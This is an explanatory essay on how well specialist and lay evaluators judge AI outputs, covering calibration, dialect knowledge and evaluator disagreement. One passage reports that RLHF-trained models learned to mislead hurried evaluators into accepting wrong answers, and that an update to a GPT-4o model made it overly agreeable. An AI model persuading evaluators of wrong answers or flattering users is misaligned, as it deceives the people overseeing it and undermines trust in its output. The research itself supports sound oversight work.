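The gap in knowledge between specialists and non-specialists can be large. David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would give 25%.

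The gap arose partly because Rein and colleagues paid question writers a bonus for questions that specialists got right and non-specialists got wrong. Ordinary questions would probably produce a smaller gap. Evaluators also check a finished answer, which may be easier than answering the question themselves. Still, the result shows that half an hour of searching does not always let non-specialists match people with years of training.

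Rein and colleagues built GPQA to study how people could supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. GPT-4 scored 39% on it at the time. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored specialists on the hardest subset, and by the end of 2025 the best models were above 90%. On questions like these, even a specialist evaluator is now likely to be wrong more often than the best models.

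Evaluators themselves report difficulty judging facts. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) worked with Indian civil-society organisations to test three models on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote the questions, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and 23 native speakers judged the answers. The judges said afterwards that they found accuracy hard to assess and were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. For accuracy, the guidelines had asked only whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct, based on general knowledge.

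The researchers chose not to write reference answers, partly because that would have taken a lot of expert time. As a result, nobody knows how accurate the evaluators were. Hamna and colleagues recommend that experts judge accuracy and safety using a separate set of criteria. Native speakers could then concentrate on whether an answer is clear and practical, which they may judge better than a doctor from another region.

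### Knowing which errors matter

Non-specialists may miss errors even when they have all the relevant information. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated translations from the previous year's WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Crowdworkers had scored some machine translations above human ones. Freitag's team asked professional translators to mark every error and its severity, with the whole document in view. The ranking changed substantially, and the human translations were clearly ahead. The professionals' more detailed method probably accounts for some of the change.

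From 2021, WMT used error marking by professionals to test automatic measures of translation quality. In 2024 its main competition adopted a simpler method, in which evaluators mark the faulty passages and then give an overall score. Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who developed the method, reported similar quality at lower cost, without needing evaluators trained in the full system of error types. Marking each error may therefore make up for some missing expertise.

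In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how specialists and laypeople evaluated AI outputs. GPT-5.6, sometimes in the role of a friend or therapist, replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. Evaluators looked for places where the replies soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also reinforce an unfair grievance while sounding kind.

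Two clinically trained evaluators each coded 60 replies. In a separate study, 94 American adults each judged three replies, so each reply had about three lay verdicts. The detection rate below is the share of instances found by both specialists that the lay majority also found. The false-flag rate is the share of instances where the lay majority reported a behaviour that both specialists considered absent. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

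| Behaviour | Agreement between specialists (kappa) | Agreement between laypeople (ICC) | Lay detection rate | Lay false-flag rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | 0.41 |

The two agreement columns use different statistics. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the people scoring them. It is usually close to the weighted kappa that Chi and colleagues used for the specialists, so the different statistics are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the groups judged different sets of replies, and the estimate of the specialists' agreement on endorsement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

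Chi and colleagues conclude that laypeople have a blind spot for endorsement, because the lay majority found only 18 of 30 instances. But the majority's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 for all three behaviours, which suggests that it could distinguish endorsing replies about as well as soothing ones but needed more evidence before reporting endorsement. Worked examples might therefore raise the detection rate at the expense of more false flags, without necessarily making laypeople more accurate overall. With a neutral cut-off, a d′ of 1.3 corresponds to about 74% accuracy. The calculation is rough, since a sample of 30 is compatible with a detection rate from 42% to 75%.

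Lay evaluators' ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. They rated the friend's replies and the therapist's almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, even though the friend's replies contained more endorsement and less reframing.

An earlier comparison found that laypeople were also more generous than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from three experts and a larger number of crowdworkers on 21 scales. They rated 200 text conversations in which one side shared a problem and the other offered support. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 scales.

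Some disagreements were about the basic meaning of a reply. In one dataset, 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive had at least one crowdworker who thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers gave it four different labels, one of which was "dismissing emotions".

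The ratings of the people who had asked for support are another reasonable standard. On six scales, the crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the support-seekers may have inflated their ratings. A company that wants to know whether users feel supported should ask users, but their answers will not show whether a reply follows good practice.

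Even after an hour of training, crowdworkers judging how well replies explored a person's feelings still agreed with experts less (kappa of 0.51) than pairs of experts agreed with each other (0.74 to 0.84). But on emotional warmth, the same crowdworkers agreed with the experts' median rating (0.70) more closely than the experts agreed with one another (0.35 to 0.56).

Specialists may also be unable to write down everything they know. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. When the model already had information about an expert's background, adding the expert's own written criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, and a person might use them better than a small model. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that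 a layperson with a specialist's checklist will judge as well as the specialist.

### Fluent and persuasive writing

Persuasive writing can mislead evaluators even when they could find the error with more time. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. If evaluators miss an error, the training doesn't discourage it, and anything that makes a wrong answer more convincing earns a higher rating.

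Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems with known solutions. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers increased by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The study shows how persuasive writing affects hurried evaluators, but it did not compare specialists with non-specialists, so it does not show how much expertise protects them.

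OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable. The company said users in early trials had seemed to like the new version, and that a training signal based on user thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

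An evaluator may also defer to a persuasive AI judge. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recruited five people with advanced degrees, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to judge long reports by AI research tools. In the "near-expert" condition, the computer scientists chose questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately.

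The researchers then showed the evaluators 151 cases where they had disagreed with an AI judge about whether part of a report was relevant, along with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The evaluators could keep their verdict, switch to the AI judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. Near-experts switched significantly more often (p = 0.004), while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

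The AI judge may have been right, so switching is not necessarily a mistake. The statistical test also seems to treat the 151 decisions as independent, although they came from only five people. The result suggests that evaluators are easier to persuade outside their own speciality but does not show that they became less accurate.

The other figures in the study are also about agreement with the AI judge:

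| Measure | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the answer | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations support the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims have enough support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average score | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is closer to near-experts than to deep experts. The average scores fit this, but the judge agreed more with deep experts on relevance. The rank correlations are higher for near-experts on every measure. But the two columns come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the 8-point difference in the last row is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI research tools changed.

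If the conclusion is right, companies that check an AI judge against people from a neighbouring field will overestimate how well it matches true specialists. They should at least keep the AI judge's verdict hidden until the evaluators have given their own.

### When models match or beat people

Non-specialists are not always the best alternative when specialists are scarce. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) asked 24 undergraduate linguistics students to decide whether sentences from TED talks expressed an opinion or feeling. If a sentence did, the students also decided whether it concerned the speaker's emotions, someone's behaviour or the quality of a thing. A senior linguist's classifications of 440 sentences served as the correct answers.

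Three language models agreed with the linguist more than the students did on all three categories. For emotions, the models' agreement with the linguist ranged from 0.37 to 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. The students' agreement with the linguist was 0.25. On the simpler question of whether a sentence expressed any opinion or feeling, the models did about as well as the students or slightly better.

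The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because their figure covers two students and the linguist, so it also counts disagreements between the students. A rough correction puts the average agreement between one student and the linguist on emotions at 0.26, still lower than the figure for any of the three models. However, the students were not native English speakers, and one linguist's opinion is weak ground truth for a subjective task. Even the best model agreed with the linguist only moderately.

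Some groups of students also shared the same mistakes. On talks about entertainment, they agreed well with one another but poorly with the linguist.

Models and specialists may find different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of research papers on microbes and cancer, GPT-5 found three errors that the human evaluator had missed, but only one of the four errors in the presentation of results that the human had caught. Two other models reported errors that were invented or distorted. A specialist who checks each item on a model's list of possible errors might therefore find more than either would alone.

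Specialists also miss things they don't think to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested AI answers to questions about scientific papers. All ten compared the answers with the papers, but only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. The others noticed wrong citations by accident, if at all. A non-specialist with a checklist could have verified the citations.

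Other studies give reasons not to rely on models alone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had labelled. The best standard model averaged 69% accuracy, with results for individual datasets ranging from below 50% to above 80%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Tseng and colleagues did not test non-specialists, who might have done worse.

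In another experiment by Hwang and colleagues, 15 AI researchers checked whether the sources cited in AI reports fully supported 80 claims. The researchers disagreed with the AI judge on 31% of the claims, and in 85% of those cases the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

### Outputs that few people can judge

Only a few people in the world may be qualified to evaluate some outputs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors.

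Even a simple mistake, such as a plus in place of a minus, can be hard to find in a long proof because the reader must follow every step. Someone from another branch of mathematics may not be able to do that. The three withdrawals mean that at least 0.4% of the manuscripts had a serious error. They are weak evidence about the rest, because few people could have read many of the manuscripts closely in one day.

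With a proof checker, the evaluator's knowledge of the field matters much less. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If a wrong sign makes a step invalid, the program rejects the proof, however convincing the prose version sounds.

The program checks the theorem exactly as the author wrote it in the formal language, so someone still has to confirm that the formal version matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets these conventions may prove something easier than intended. If the theorem's assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

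Checking the theorem statement requires someone who knows both Lean and the field, but it usually takes far less time than reading the proof. The evaluator's familiarity with the field matters least when the theorem has a short statement, uses definitions specialists have already examined, and has a complete proof with no extra axioms. A specialist still needs to judge whether the result is new or important.

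This method doesn't work for most safety judgements because nobody can state the rule precisely enough. There is no formal definition of a reply that reinforces an unfair grievance, or of a chemistry answer that gives a poisoner real help. Simple programs can still check parts of an output, such as whether a cited paper exists or the arithmetic in a drug dose is correct, which would give specialists more time for the questions only they can answer.

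## Do evaluators know when a judgement is beyond them?

Bergman and Diab recommend letting evaluators skip a text that is too hard and leave it to someone better qualified. This helps only if evaluators notice when a text is too hard for them. Recruitment also relies on self-knowledge, because companies and researchers often accept evaluators' own accounts of the languages and subjects they know.

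Confidence can be useful even when it is too high. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 texts. They feel 95% sure about 60 of them and get 57 right, and they feel 90% sure about the other 40 and get only 23 right. Their calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy, is poor because they are 93% sure on average but only 80% accurate. But they have good resolution, meaning that they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If they skipped the 40 texts they were less sure about, 95% of their remaining verdicts would be correct. An evaluator who felt 80% sure about every text and got 80 right would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which texts to skip.

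### Confidence about faces

In both of their York experiments, Zhou and colleagues asked the students how sure they were of each answer, as a percentage.

| Photographs | Faces | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at study and test | Own-race | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Same at study and test | Other-race | 85.6% | 88.3% | 2.7 |
| Different at study and test | Own-race | 75.3% | 84.3% | 9.0 |
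| Different at study and test | Other-race | 71.1% | 82.5% | 11.4 |

With the same photographs, the students were 3.0 points less accurate on other-race faces but only 1.7 points less confident. With different photographs, they were 4.2 points less accurate and 1.8 points less confident. They therefore noticed only about half of the extra difficulty.

Task difficulty affected overconfidence more than race did. Changing the photographs added about 8 points, while changing race added 1 or 2. The students were most overconfident about strangers in the second experiment, where they were 75.7% sure on average but only 59.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. If evaluators are similar, they may be overconfident about any hard text, including one in their own dialect.

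The students made the opposite mistake about other people, overestimating how much race would matter. For each face, they estimated how many of 30 people of the same race as the face would answer correctly, and how many of 30 people of a different race. In the first experiment they expected a gap of about 14 points, but the true gap was about 4. In the second they expected about 11, and the true gap was about 6. Asking for the two numbers together may have encouraged the students to make them different. Even so, a manager's intuition about how much unfamiliarity affects evaluators could be as unreliable as the evaluators' intuition about themselves.

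### Confident eyewitnesses

Courts have a similar problem, since confident witnesses are persuasive even when they are wrong. Research suggests that confidence is still related to accuracy. According to *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a review by Wixted and Wells found that highly confident identifications were usually 95% to 100% correct under good conditions, such as a fair line-up.

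The evidence is mixed on whether this also holds when the suspect is of another race. Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek (2018), in *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, tested 389 White Americans on White and Black faces in two experiments. After studying each face, participants predicted whether they would recognise it later. In the test, they judged whether each face was old or new and rated their confidence in that answer.

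Participants were more accurate when they felt more confident after answering. When they said they had seen a face before and felt completely sure, they were right about 85% of the time in one experiment and 93% in the other. At the lowest levels of confidence, they were close to guessing. Completely confident answers were about equally accurate for both races, although participants were worse at recognising Black faces overall. They seem to have allowed for this difficulty by giving Black faces the top confidence rating less often. But this comparison leaves out more than a third of the participants, because they never felt completely sure about a face of one race or the other.

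Predictions were much less useful. Participants later recognised only about 64% of the faces they had felt most sure of remembering. In the second experiment, where the other-race effect was larger, they recognised 70% of such White faces and 59% of such Black faces. Evaluators who say at recruitment that they can handle a dialect are also predicting how well they will do, before they have seen the texts.

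Töredi and colleagues found that even when participants rated their confidence after deciding, the same level of confidence went with lower accuracy for faces of another race. When White participants were more than 90% sure of an identification, their estimated accuracy was 95% to 99% for White targets and 82% to 93% for an Asian target. When they were 51% to 70% sure, it was 80% to 89% for White targets and 55% to 68% for the Asian target. However, the researchers had discarded one of the two Asian targets because of a biased line-up, so the result depends on a single Asian man's face. Overall measures of calibration also showed no significant difference by race.

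These results bear on a dispute between two theories. In the constant likelihood ratio model, people know when conditions are poor and lower their confidence to match, as Nguyen and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Under the optimality hypothesis, poor conditions reduce both people's accuracy and their ability to judge it. That would be worse for AI evaluation, because the evaluators who most needed to skip a text would be the least able to tell that they should.

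Unlike eyewitnesses, who rely on memory, evaluators can look at the text again. Jeckeln and O'Toole (2024), in *Does confidence predict face-identification accuracy for same-race and other-race faces?*, removed most of the memory demand by showing three photographs at once, two of them of the same person. The 27 White and 27 Black participants picked the odd one out, and after every two trials they chose the trial they felt surer about. They were more accurate on the chosen trials for both own-race and other-race faces, so they had some awareness of their mistakes. But the White participants' choices were related to how difficult the trials were only for White faces. That part of the analysis used about a dozen data points per group, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

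Confidence also predicts accuracy better for some people than for others. Dodson (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Eyewitnesses*, describes an experiment where participants tried to pick faces from line-ups and then took a standard test of face recognition. Among people who were 100% confident, those slightly above average on the test were right about 90% of the time, and those slightly below average nearly 60%. The weakest recognisers were not much more accurate when completely confident than when they had no confidence. A company that knows only how confident its evaluators are can't tell the stronger recognisers from the weaker ones.

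### Claims to know a dialect

In Abu Farha and Magdy's sarcasm study, evaluators' claims to know a variety of Arabic were a poor guide to their accuracy. For seven combinations of evaluators and text, such as Egyptians judging Gulf Arabic, some evaluators claimed to know the variety and others did not. Those who claimed to know it scored higher in two of the seven, the same in one and lower in four. Their largest advantage was among Maghrebi speakers judging Gulf text (0.46 against 0.17), but the Maghrebi speakers who claimed to know Gulf Arabic made only 43 judgements.

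The evaluators may have had different standards for "knowing" a variety, so two people with the same ability could give different answers. Only 16 of the 22 said they knew Modern Standard Arabic, even though Arabic speakers learn it at school. Among the Egyptians, those who said they knew it scored 0.15 on standard text, and the rest scored 0.23.

Bergman and Diab warn that people who know Egyptian Arabic from the media may overestimate their fluency and miss local meanings, but the sarcasm study provides little support for this. Ten of the eleven evaluators from outside Egypt said they knew Egyptian Arabic, and as groups they did about as well on Egyptian text as the Egyptians. Still, sarcasm may not depend on the local expressions Bergman and Diab have in mind, and they offer the warning as advice without measuring how common the mistake is.

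The evidence is clearer that people fail to notice when a text is in another dialect. The Egyptian evaluators labelled 88% of Egyptian sentences as Egyptian, but also 55% of sentences in other varieties. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 and a very lenient criterion (c = −0.65). Some short sentences may read the same in several dialects, so some of these errors may not involve a misunderstanding. But an evaluator who mistakes a Gulf text for Egyptian has no reason to skip it.

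Any evaluator will probably notice an unknown word, but may miss that a familiar one, such as *zamel*, has a different local meaning. Confidence ratings are therefore likely to be least useful for the coded language and false friends that cause some of the most serious mistakes.

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, gives a small example of how recruitment questions can fail. Four graduate students judged whether 400 tweets, many of them in African American English, were toxic. Two had no criteria, and the other two had five hours of training in a detailed scoring system. All four said they were familiar with some regional or minority varieties of English.

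The two untrained students rated their confidence in their work at 2 and 3 out of 5, while the trained students gave ratings of 4.5 and 4. One untrained student wrote, "many African American English I found hard to understand accurately". Hou asked about minority varieties in general, so that student's "yes" may have been honest, but a recruiter could not have used it to predict the difficulty the student noticed once the work began.

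The higher ratings don't show that training improved anyone's understanding. The trained students were different people, and one had studied African American English before. The other explained that the scoring guide counted a phrase as aggressive if some people saw it that way, regardless of how the author had used it. That student may have been confident about applying the rule but not about the meaning. The trained pair agreed more closely (kappa of 0.75 against 0.52), but Hou had no ground truth to check either pair against.

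### Confidence in judgements of text

Outside dialect research, the evidence on people who judge text is also mixed. The evaluators in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* knew that accuracy was hard for them to judge. A literature review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which evaluators' confidence was usually reliable, and one in which using that confidence improved their combined verdicts. According to the same review, unskilled evaluators tend to overestimate their ability.

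People's average confidence can be close to their actual accuracy even when their most confident answers are unreliable. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answering yes/no questions estimated their accuracy at 70% on average, when it was about 66%. But they were highly overconfident when they said they were 100% sure, and companies would be least likely to check those answers.

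People sometimes doubt their judgements but don't act on those doubts. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) rated how logical arguments were. They gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, but were less confident about those ratings. The researchers cite a similar result for AI errors from Nahar and colleagues (2025), whose participants rated text with minor fabrications as fairly accurate but felt less sure about it. Confidence ratings might therefore reveal some errors that verdicts alone would hide.

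Polished writing may suppress such doubts, because an answer that looks complete gives an evaluator less reason to feel unsure. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

Experts don't necessarily know when they are wrong. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared people's ratings with known correct answers. On a five-point scale, experts' average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their familiarity with the subject did not predict correctness (r = .013). Among junior raters, confidence was only very weakly related to correctness (r = .095). These correlations pool ratings from different people, so they could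 hide a stronger relationship within each person if some people habitually choose higher numbers than others. The ratings were also of research, and evaluators may find it easier to notice that a dialect is unfamiliar than that they have misjudged a study.

Researchers still need to measure confidence and accuracy together on AI outputs from familiar and unfamiliar categories. They could add a confidence question to the crossed experiment on dialects with almost no extra work.

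### Using confidence ratings

Confidence is most useful for comparing verdicts by the same person. A company can ask evaluators how sure they are after each verdict and send the items each evaluator is least sure about to someone who knows the category better. It should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because those include the mistakes that the evaluator didn't notice.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a way of doing this for language models' answers. The method sorts answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, and people then check a sample from each group. The models were often overconfident, by as much as 59.6 points on one benchmark, but the method still works because it uses confidence only to sort the answers.

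The same approach would work for human verdicts. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts on texts in a half-known dialect and feels sure about 700 of them. A speaker of the dialect checks 100 of the sure verdicts and 100 of the unsure ones, and finds 95 and 70 correct. The estimated accuracy is then

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%

Of the roughly 125 wrong verdicts, about 90 are among the unsure ones, so sending every unsure item to the dialect speaker would catch most of the errors but miss the 35 or so among the sure ones. If the two samples had been equally accurate, the company would have learned that this evaluator's confidence did not help it decide what to check.

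An AI judge's confidence also needs checking. In *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models marked students' work and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's ratings barely varied, and for two of the three, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. The researchers ignored the ratings and weighted each model by how accurate it had been.

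Companies should choose human evaluators by their accuracy on gold items from the relevant category. People who volunteer to judge a subject don't always know it well enough. In *SafeTutors* (2026), nine of 33 crowdworkers failed a short test in the subject they were going to judge. The test also has to cover the right skill. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, used English examples in its practice tests, so passing showed that evaluators understood the task but not that they knew the language they would be judging.

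## When evaluators disagree, is one of them wrong?

Gold items can measure an evaluator's accuracy only if each item has a correct verdict. In a face-recognition test, a face either was or was not shown before, but no such fact settles many safety verdicts, such as whether a joke demeans women. Researchers have to count some disagreements as mistakes to catch evaluators who misread the text, but if they count all of them, they may find a familiarity gap where there is only a difference of opinion.

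### One verdict, three reasons

Suppose a gay man asks a chatbot to write a birthday message to a gay friend. In his request he calls the friend by an anti-gay slur that the two use affectionately, and the chatbot repeats it in the message. The slur is reclaimed, meaning some members of the group it targets have adopted it for their own use. The company's policy forbids slurs, except reclaimed ones that the user introduced.

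Three evaluators flag the message. Ada misunderstands it as an insult to the friend because she has never heard the word used affectionately. Ben gets the joke but misapplies the policy because he has forgotten the exception. Carol gets the joke and remembers the exception, but she disagrees with the policy because of a difference in values. She believes a chatbot should never use the word, because a chatbot belongs to no group and cannot reclaim anything.

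The verdicts are identical, so the company cannot use them to tell these reasons apart. Ada needs an explanation of the word, and Ben needs a reminder of the rule. Carol's verdict is also incorrect under this policy, because evaluators must apply the rules even when they disagree with them, but she may be right that the company should change the rule. If the policy had forbidden only "demeaning language", it would not have settled whether the message was allowed, so one evaluator could have flagged it and another passed it without either making a mistake.

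### Members and non-members of the targeted group

A gay evaluator would be less likely to make Ada's mistake. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) treats shared identity as a kind of expertise for this reason, and suggests letting the people a comment targets determine the ground truth. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither, and found that identity made a significant difference to ratings of comments about these groups.

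For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 evaluators living in the United States rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. Of these posts, 2,520 were machine-written statements and 4,302 were versions in which GPT-4o had added a conversation around the statement. Three members of the group concerned and three non-members rated how toxic each post was to that group.

Group members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. If we take the members' judgments as correct, non-members more often missed harm in posts about Asian people and more often overstated it in posts about women and about Jewish, Black and LGBTQ+ people. The two errors were more evenly balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

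Some of this disagreement would have arisen even if the groups did not differ, because three people are a small sample. Suppose that on every post, one in five members of a group holds the minority view. The probability that most of a randomly chosen trio will hold that view is 3(0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³, or 10.4%. Two trios from the same group will therefore reach different verdicts on about 19% of posts (2 × 0.104 × 0.896). The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers of misses and overstatements, but for several groups one was much more common than the other.

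Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating members' verdicts as the gold standard. Their question supports this, because they asked how harmful a comment was to a particular community, and members should know more about how their community would react. But three members may not represent their community well. For instance, 90% of the Jewish evaluators were men. Knowing how a community would react also doesn't settle whether a text breaks a company's written policy.

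The researchers also trained a language model on different sets of verdicts. It was 75.2% accurate when trained on members' verdicts, 74.9% when trained on everyone's, and 72.3% when trained on non-members'. The difference between the first two figures is two of the 669 test posts. The test also used members' verdicts as the standard for accuracy, so these results cannot show that members are right.

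### Disagreement within a community

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026), a later study that shares two researchers with *ModelCitizens*, disputes this use of members' verdicts. The researchers chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, one aimed at Black people, one at LGBTQ+ people and one at women. Between six and nine members of the targeted community judged each set. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

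Agreement was very low. When participants supposed that the author was a member, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20. The researchers recruited through networks for people in AI, partly to keep education and knowledge of the field similar, so even people with similar backgrounds disagreed.

Some disagreements were about meaning, as when two readers gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one thought of Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Others were about personal boundaries. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, seeing it as belonging more to gay men. Chance and colleagues conclude that membership alone does not produce reliable labels. However, they asked people for their own preferences and gave them no policy to apply, so members might agree more under a written rule.

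Many verdicts also changed with the supposed identity of the author. An AI reply has no such identity, so evaluators must decide whether to treat the chatbot as an outsider or as someone writing on the user's behalf. If the policy doesn't address this, each evaluator has to choose.

Detailed guidelines don't remove disagreement either, as the November 2026 study of sexism in three Arabic dialects shows. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their nine evaluators a definition of sexism, with examples of eight types in their own dialect. The evaluators averaged 98.3% accuracy on gold items, but the three native speakers of each dialect still split on 34.1% of comments.

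Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. When 96 comments reappeared in later batches, evaluators repeated their earlier verdict 93.4% of the time. An evaluator who slips at random on a share *e* of comments contradicts an earlier verdict with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a contradiction rate of 6.6% implies *e* is about 3.4%. Three evaluators with identical opinions who slipped that often would split on about 10% of comments (1 − 0.966³), less than a third of the observed figure. The true slip rate may be somewhat higher, since evaluators could have remembered some earlier verdicts.

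Much of the remaining disagreement looks like a difference in criterion. The three Moroccans labelled between 33% and 55% of comments sexist, whereas the three Egyptians differed by less than four percentage points. One Saudi comment described a wife's duty as "obedience and raising the children", and two of the three Saudi evaluators called it sexist. A native speaker is unlikely to misunderstand that comment. The evaluators may have disagreed about whether it met the guidelines' definition, or about how men and women should live. We can't tell which from the gold items, because Bazaid and Zubiaga chose clear cases for them.

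### Demographic groups and personal beliefs

*DICES Dataset* by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) has the most verdicts per item of these studies of AI outputs. In it, 123 Americans each judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation.

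In-house safety experts also judged the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts define the rules, so they are the best authority on what the rules mean. Some of the crowd's verdicts were probably errors in applying them. For example, the rules covered chatbots that promote brands, which a layperson may not think of as a danger. Other raters may have thought the experts were too strict. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish sincere beliefs from errors and poor task design.

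Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the same verdicts to test whether demographic groups have distinct views. Their index is a ratio:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The ratio divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but race did for some groups, and so did race combined with gender. White men had the highest ratio, at 0.218/0.173 = 1.26. Asian women had the lowest, at 0.073/0.134 = 0.54, so they agreed with other people more than with one another.

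Only the White men's ratio remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the sample included nine White men. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute these men's agreement to a strong tendency to answer "safe". That tendency is a matter of criterion and doesn't show that they judged better or worse than others. Agreement was low within every group, so a company could predict little about an evaluator's verdicts from that person's race and gender.

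Evaluators' beliefs may explain more of their disagreement than their race does. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, a follow-up to the 2019 experiment on African American English, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Participants with more racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive (r = −.51), and these beliefs explained about 26% of the variance in those ratings. Black participants found the same posts more offensive than White participants did, by 0.30 standard deviations, but race explained only about 1% of the variance. Black and White participants did not differ significantly on posts in African American English. In a second study, with 173 participants, more conservative people rated posts containing a reclaimed slur as more racist.

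The researchers didn't define toxicity because they wanted people's own perceptions. Beliefs might matter less to evaluators with detailed guidelines, but someone who doesn't consider a statement racist may also not see that a rule against racism applies to it.

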